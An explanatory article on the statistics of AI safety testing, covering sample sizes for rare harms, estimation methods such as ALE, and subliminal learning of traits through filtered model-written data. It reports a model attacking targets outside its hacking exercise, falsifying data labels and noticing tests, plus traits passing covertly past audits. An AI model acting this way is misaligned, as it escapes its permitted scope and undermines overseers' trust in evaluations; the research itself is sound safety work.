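| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | just under 50% | 460,514 |

For a harm at one in 10,000, the clean result provides almost no evidence, because both versions of the model would almost always produce it. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger test suites.

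By the same arithmetic, small tests are enough for common harms, since the zero-finding bound requires only 299 clean prompts to bound the harm rate at 1%. Critics who call safety benchmarks almost worthless are therefore wrong about harms this common, and Kaur argues that a clean AdvBench result supports a stronger claim about them than developers usually make.

At a harm rate of 1%, she finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because both results are reassuring. At that rate the worse model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also points towards the better model.

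How much evidence a release needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A test with no failures then has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

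Kaur also audited eight test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but none has the 2,995 needed to keep false passes below 5% at a harm rate of 0.1%. The largest, with 2,100 prompts, would wrongly pass a model with that harm rate 12% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

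The audit assumes the harm rates and uses only the number of prompts from each suite, so it is a calculation about sample sizes. Two of the suites are not designed to provoke harmful output. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions.

Better attacks can reduce the number of trials. If a team of testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a failure would not change those odds. Kaur therefore asks developers to test their attack method on a model known to have the dangerous capability, much as a developer tests a judge on known harmful examples. She found that developers almost never report the result.

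### Test prompts and real requests

More prompts don't help if they differ from the requests that users send. To measure that difference, Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the suites had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real questions. The suites could still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since most real users aren't attacking the model. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

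The Astra tests show that small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. In a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. The 20,000 clean runs in the table above used prompts that explained the harm from inaccurate labels. The upper limit on the falsification rate for those runs is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo measured without the explanation.

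A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Apollo's samples from Astra mentioned the possibility of a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Running the same test more times would not make them substantial evidence.

### Measuring something more common

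Directly measuring the rate of a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs takes hundreds of thousands of graded outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for easier measurements from which they can calculate that rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one to four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and Wu and Hilton established the true values with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

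Their more successful approach was importance sampling. The program draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours those likely to cause the target output. It then weights each input that does cause it by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution. Pinterest's weights for its sampled posts correct for unequal selection in the same way. The method works only if the program can find inputs that cause the output.

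The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. In one version, the program records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The program then counts how many of these would produce the target. The estimate assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

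Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. But Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to targets whose true probabilities they knew, and a developer measuring an unknown rate has no such targets.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that the independence assumption mainly makes estimates for rare events too high. For a safety limit, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, if a score must pass five levels, and one in ten inputs at each level reaches the next, the event has a probability of one in 100,000, but a few hundred samples per level are enough to measure each step.

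In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. They score each prompt by how likely it is to elicit the behaviour, then use the highest scores in a small test to predict the highest scores in a much larger set. Suppose that one prompt in 10 has at least a 0.0001% chance of causing the failure, one in 100 has at least a 0.001% chance, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01% chance. If that pattern continues, one prompt in a million has at least a 10% chance. A test of 1,000 prompts can establish the first three figures, but the last depends entirely on the pattern continuing.

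These methods look for rare inputs. A failure can also be rare because the model seldom makes the wrong random choice on an ordinary prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies this case by fixing the input. According to the paper, training a second model to predict failures doesn't avoid the problem, because its training data would contain only one failure in every 1/μ runs, where μ is the failure rate.

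### How ALE works

Reichherzer and colleagues also keep the prompt fixed in their experiments. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), measures how rare a failure has become after safety training. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The model fails when its code uses a plain equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand runs of either the original or the fine-tuned model usually produced no failures, so that many runs couldn't show whether the training had helped.

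The first step makes the failure common by reversing the effect of the training. For every possible next token, the program compares its probability in the original model, p_original, with its probability in the fine-tuned model, p_tuned. It then samples from an amplified model in which the token's probability is proportional to

p_original × (p_original / p_tuned)^α.

The amplified model is the same as the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the original at α = 0. Values above 0 move it past the original in the direction of the failure. If the original chooses an unsafe token 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.1%, and there is only one alternative token, the amplified model chooses the unsafe token about 9% of the time at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

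The second step finds the best α at which to measure. On a graph of the logarithm of the failure rate against α, the points often lie close to a straight line, which the program can extend back to the rare rates. But a failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the line bends as failures become very common, and the measurement has to come from before the bend.

The program finds the bend without grading any outputs by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the amplified model from the original. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the amplified model was than the original to write each output. If failing and not failing were the only two possible outputs, the divergence would level off at −ln q once the amplified model always failed, where q is the original failure rate. For q = 1 in 10,000, that is 9.2. Real failures can take many forms, so q can't be calculated from the level,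 but the shape of the curve shows roughly where the bend begins. The scan takes 128 ungraded runs at each of 13 to 23 settings for a typical prompt. It picked α = 4.5 in the password example.

The third step grades 1,024 new runs at that setting. In the example 124 of them failed, or 12.1%. Extending the line also requires its slope, and ALE gets this from the same failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which those outputs' log-probabilities change with α. The program can calculate that rate for each sampled failure from the token probabilities. If P* is the measured failure rate and s the slope, the estimated rate at a target setting β is

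P* × exp[(β − α) × s].

With an assumed slope of 1.5, the 12.1% in the example would imply a failure rate of about 14 in 100,000 for the original model and 3.2 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned one.

ALE also calculates a second estimate from the same runs by importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability in the target model divided by its probability in the amplified one. This estimate doesn't assume a straight-line trend, but it can count only the failures that the amplified model produces. ALE reports the extrapolated figure and uses the reweighted one as a check.

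### Where ALE succeeds and where it misses

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 targets, each a particular failure in a particular version of the model. For 37 of them, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, with rates as low as a few failures in 100,000 runs. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. In 1,024 ordinary runs per target, most short-expression targets showed no failures.

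Earlier methods need more grading. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) fit the line to several graded settings. When Reichherzer and colleagues gave that approach the same number of labels as ALE, its typical error was a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE. Following Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), a version of importance sampling uses graded trial runs to choose its setting. It was more accurate than ALE on short expressions, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19, but it used about four times as many labels.

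Twelve of the targets were complete functions from a security benchmark, where failures can take several forms. A selection shows how the two estimates from ALE's runs can go wrong. A value of 1 means that the estimate equals the direct count, and a value below 1 means that it is too low:

| Task and version | Direct count | Extrapolated | Reweighted | Real failures also found in amplified runs |
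|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, later version | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier version | 20 in 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Search patterns, later version | 29 in 150,016 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |
| Key size, earlier version | 37 in 5,120 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 100% |

The file-conversion estimate was about eight times too low. The training had taught the model to open files with a safe function. In all eight remaining failures, the model used that function but didn't handle an error properly. Reversing the training brings back what it suppressed, but not necessarily other kinds of failure, such as these.

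Reweighted estimates can be off by much more. The estimate for the later encryption model was 77 times too low, because none of the programs that failed in the direct count appeared in the amplified runs. In a separate experiment, moving the measuring point three steps further made one estimate 283 times too low. A single output that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a nearby setting was missing from the new batch. An auditor would have seen many failures in that batch and no sign that this one was missing.

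The tally of 37 out of 41 is also somewhat favourable to ALE. It includes only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, because targets with fewer have no reliable true value, but a developer most needs estimates for those targets. The tally also leaves out two targets that ALE would have overestimated by factors of 11 and 71. They fall under a rule that ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified runs fail, which Reichherzer and colleagues added after they had obtained the direct counts for both targets. Including both would make the tally 37 out of 43.

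All the evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code. ALE needs two versions of a model that share a tokenizer, and the full token probabilities of both, so an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can't use it. It also needs a fixed test for failure and a direction of amplification that makes the failure common.

### Can an estimate support a certificate?

An error in the slope affects the estimate more the further the line is extended. In the password example, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps from the measuring point. If the average slope over that distance were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the true failure rate would be three times the estimate.

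More graded runs would make the slope at the measuring point more precise, but they can't show whether the line stays straight beyond it. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that curvature can change the logarithm of the estimate by up to C × Δ²/2, where Δ is the distance from the measuring point and C is the greatest curvature over that distance. At a distance of 5.5, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to 4.5 even if C is only 0.1. ALE can estimate the curvature at the measuring point but not the maximum over the whole distance, so it can't give a numerical limit on the error.

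A developer who instead relied on the track record and treated three times the ALE estimate as an upper limit would have been wrong about the file-conversion target. Even if the other 40 targets stayed within that limit, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another target exceeds it would be about 11%. That figure also assumes that the targets are independent, although many share a prompt or a fine-tuned model, and that the next failure resembles them.

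Reweighting is correct on average, but that isn't enough for a certificate, which has to hold even if the failures are among outputs that the amplified model almost never writes. Score-guided sampling of online posts has the same weakness. An estimate for one prompt also doesn't bound the failure rate on other prompts. ALE's formulas allow for prompts drawn at random from real use, but its published tests kept each prompt fixed.

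ALE can still help a developer decide whether a direct test is worth running. Suppose the developer needs to show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, and can grade 30,000 runs on prompts sampled from real use. If ALE, applied to the same mix of prompts, estimates the rate at two in a million, the direct test should find no failures about 94% of the time. If it estimates one in 10,000, that chance falls to 5%, and the developer should improve the model first. A wrong estimate could waste the 30,000 runs, but it wouldn't weaken a certificate based only on their results.

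## Training data that passes on a trait no single item shows

Every certificate so far depends on an expert recognising a harmful item by reading it, which is impossible for some data written by language models. A model that prefers owls can write thousands of lists of numbers, and a second model trained on them may come to prefer owls too, even though none of the lists mentions an animal.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in a preprint of July 2025, and Nature published their study in 2026.

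### The experiments

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Researchers give the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell it, for example, that it loves owls. The teacher then responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, writing code or reasoning through a maths problem. A filter discards every response that refers to the trait. The researchers then fine-tune the student, which has not been given the trait, on the remaining responses.

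The filter for number lists can be very strict. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and kept only responses made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, training students on numbers from an owl-loving teacher raised the rate at which they chose the owl as their favourite animal by 48 percentage points. Numbers from teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also made students misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations. The headline of Hughes's Live Science article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, quotes one such student's advice.

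Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can pass on a model's preference when their meaning is fixed. The teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano with a favourite animal, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the favourite animal. They fine-tuned each student model on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite animal.

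| Teacher's favourite | Sentences it paraphrased | Rise in the student's preference, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated to animals | 19.1 points |
| Dolphin | Critical of dolphins | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | Unrelated to animals | 11.1 points |
| Eagle | Critical of eagles | 12.8 points |
| Owl | Unrelated to animals | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | Unrelated to animals | 2.6 points |
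| Wolf | Unrelated to animals | 2.1 points |

A reader looking for pro-dolphin bias would have approved the second row's sentences, which insult dolphins. The insults alone did not make students like dolphins more. The control student trained on them chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model before training, and that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the starting model matters

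Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, as in the Nature Asia press summary's example of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this case. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that a training step on any teacher output either moves the student towards the teacher or is neutral.

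The reasoning is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's output on some input differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step changes the student's weights by about

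step = η × JᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive step size. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

Δ · step = η × |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The product is a square, so it can't be negative, and the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The product is zero only if the trait has no effect on that output. A student with a different starting model has a different J, so the product can be negative.

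The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how much of the trait the student will acquire. In small image classifiers, Madl measured how closely the student's first step lines up with Δ. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, on random noise. The student then recognised digits well above chance, and the alignment of its first step predicted its accuracy with a rank correlation of about 0.95. None of the screens Madl tried on pretrained language models was reliable enough to use before training.

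Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect in language models more concretely. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. This also explains why the trait doesn't pass between unrelated models, which represent the same concept in different directions.

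### When the trait fails to transfer

Some traits don't transfer even between identical models. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference usually transferred if adding the teacher's vector directly to the original model could produce it. For four animals, the vector had no effect and students did not acquire the preference.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Most open-model experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI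 doesn't disclose the training method it uses.

A negative result in one setup is weak evidence about another. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, raised the 8-billion-parameter version's preference for the target animal to almost 100%.

Rewording the data does not always remove the trait. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within each response, or paraphrasing, destroys the signal. But Gisler and colleagues found that the trait survived when the biased teacher itself wrote the paraphrases. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect that crosses model families, survives paraphrasing by another model, and depends on the share of affected data rather than the number of affected items. Diluting such data with clean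 text should therefore weaken the effect, whereas dilution did little against the 250 poisoned documents.

Demonstrations of subliminal learning also need many more than 250 items, usually tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

### Why there is nothing to label

If an expert reads all 10,000 number lists and correctly labels every one harmless, a proxy's sensitivity is undefined (0/0) because there are no harmful items to detect. A certificate that the batch contains no harmful items would be true, but a student model trained on the batch could still acquire the trait.

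The inspector could instead call every list from a biased teacher harmful. Prevalence would then be 100%, but the expert couldn't assign the reference label by reading a list, because an unbiased teacher could have written the same one.

Another option is to call an item harmful if training on it pushes a model towards the trait. In a preliminary research note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) estimated this push for individual numbers. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds or data orders. A label of this kind therefore applies to an item only in a particular training run and can't be reused for others.

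A batch can provide strong evidence of a trait even when each item provides very little. Suppose, for example, that an unbiased teacher includes the number 087 in 1% of its lists and a biased one includes it in 1.2%. Finding 087 in one list multiplies the odds that the teacher is biased by only 1.2. But in 30,000 lists, the biased teacher would include it about 360 times, compared with about 300 for the unbiased teacher, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations. Even if the inspector checked 1,000 different numbers, chance would produce an excess that large for at least one of them in only about a quarter of unbiased batches.

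The inspector also needs to know how often an unbiased teacher writes each number. That requires a reference batch, which item-by-item inspection never did.

### Where the data came from

A developer who knows which model wrote the data can test that model directly for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. The developer can also avoid training a model on the outputs of a closely related model whose traits are unknown, because traits transfer more weakly between unrelated models.

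Madl trained student models with a named entity removed from the training objective, but their probability of naming it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. Words with similar internal representations carried the preference, and this didn't require a shared starting model.

Records of authorship can also miss the cause of a trait. Long and Paulo used uniformly random numbers, with no teacher, and changed models' favourite animals only by choosing which numbers counted during training. Provenance records therefore need to cover data selection and training setup as well as authorship.

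### Statistics of the whole batch

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for a bias in the average of a dataset. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

signature = average of (embedding of the answer − embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt).

They then took the 20 terms from a large vocabulary that were closest to the signature and checked whether any related to the bias. When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the method detected 97% of biases, with a false positive rate of 7%. When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from other models, it detected 57%, with a false positive rate of 11%.

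Sensitivity is meaningful again here, but it now applies to whole datasets. The arithmetic for rare harm also applies again. If one dataset in 100 is biased towards a given topic, only about 5% of the datasets that the weaker version flags for that topic would really have the bias. An auditor who checked 20 topics at the same false positive rate would expect about two false alarms per dataset.

The method also can't tell praise from criticism, and it confused Reagan with Stalin because it tends to identify a broad category. Every dataset in the test consisted entirely of biased answers with a single target. A batch in which a tenth of the answers were biased would have a much fainter signature.

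When the trait does affect every answer, a random sample is enough to estimate the average signal. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activations over a dataset, added that average to the untrained model's activations and asked it test questions. In one test, four examples from a dataset biased towards Reagan were enough for the method to predict a rise in the model's preference for him.

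Keyword searches and a language model acting as judge found nothing in these datasets. The new method did better, but not well enough to set a limit. These are its predictions from the full method for one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Target of the bias | Preference before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
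| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The prediction for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York went in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, but a developer checking a new dataset wouldn't know which strength to choose.

### Testing a model trained on the batch

The most direct test is to train a model on the batch and observe what it does. A second model, trained on comparable data from an unbiased source, shows which changes come from the training procedure. Gisler and colleagues asked each model each of 50 questions 200 times and based their margin of error on the variation between questions, which avoids treating 10,000 related answers as independent.

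The inspected items are then the trained model's outputs, which people can label. The zero-finding bound applies again, but only to that model and that mix of prompts.

The trial has to match the real training closely, because a smaller or unrelated model, or one trained with a different method, may not acquire the trait. Nief and colleagues found that results also varied with the random seed used to generate the data, so a trial on one batch doesn't show that the next batch from the same teacher is safe.

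Testing the right model can still miss a trait if the conditions are wrong, for example if the system prompt differs from the one used in training. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen.

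Inspecting a trained model's internals can reveal a trait even when the tester doesn't know what to ask, but the evidence is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe examined which words a student model's internal changes favoured. The top words included "Dog" when they had used a steering vector to give the teacher a preference for dogs. When they had used a system prompt instead, the top words included "loneliness" and "infants", even though prompted teachers also passed on their preferences.

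Harmful behaviour may be harder to detect than a preference for a particular animal. Madl trained students on data from a sycophantic teacher, one inclined to agree with false statements, after removing words of agreement and correction from the training objective. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it. Madl warns that an audit can give false assurance when the trait is passed on in a way the audit wasn't designed to detect.

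### How far the result reaches

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model on data generated entirely by one teacher model. A pretraining corpus mixes human writing with the output of many models, and none of these studies shows that a trait spreads through such a mixture. The risk is clearest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text written by the same model or a closely related one.

The traits were also mostly simple. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it is unclear how more complex traits might transfer.

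Item-level checks still work for harm that a reader can recognise. A document with instructions for a weapon is dangerous whoever wrote it, and removing it from a pretraining corpus is as useful as before. These checks also matter for data from a biased teacher, since Gisler and colleagues expect that realistic, unfiltered data would usually mention the trait openly.
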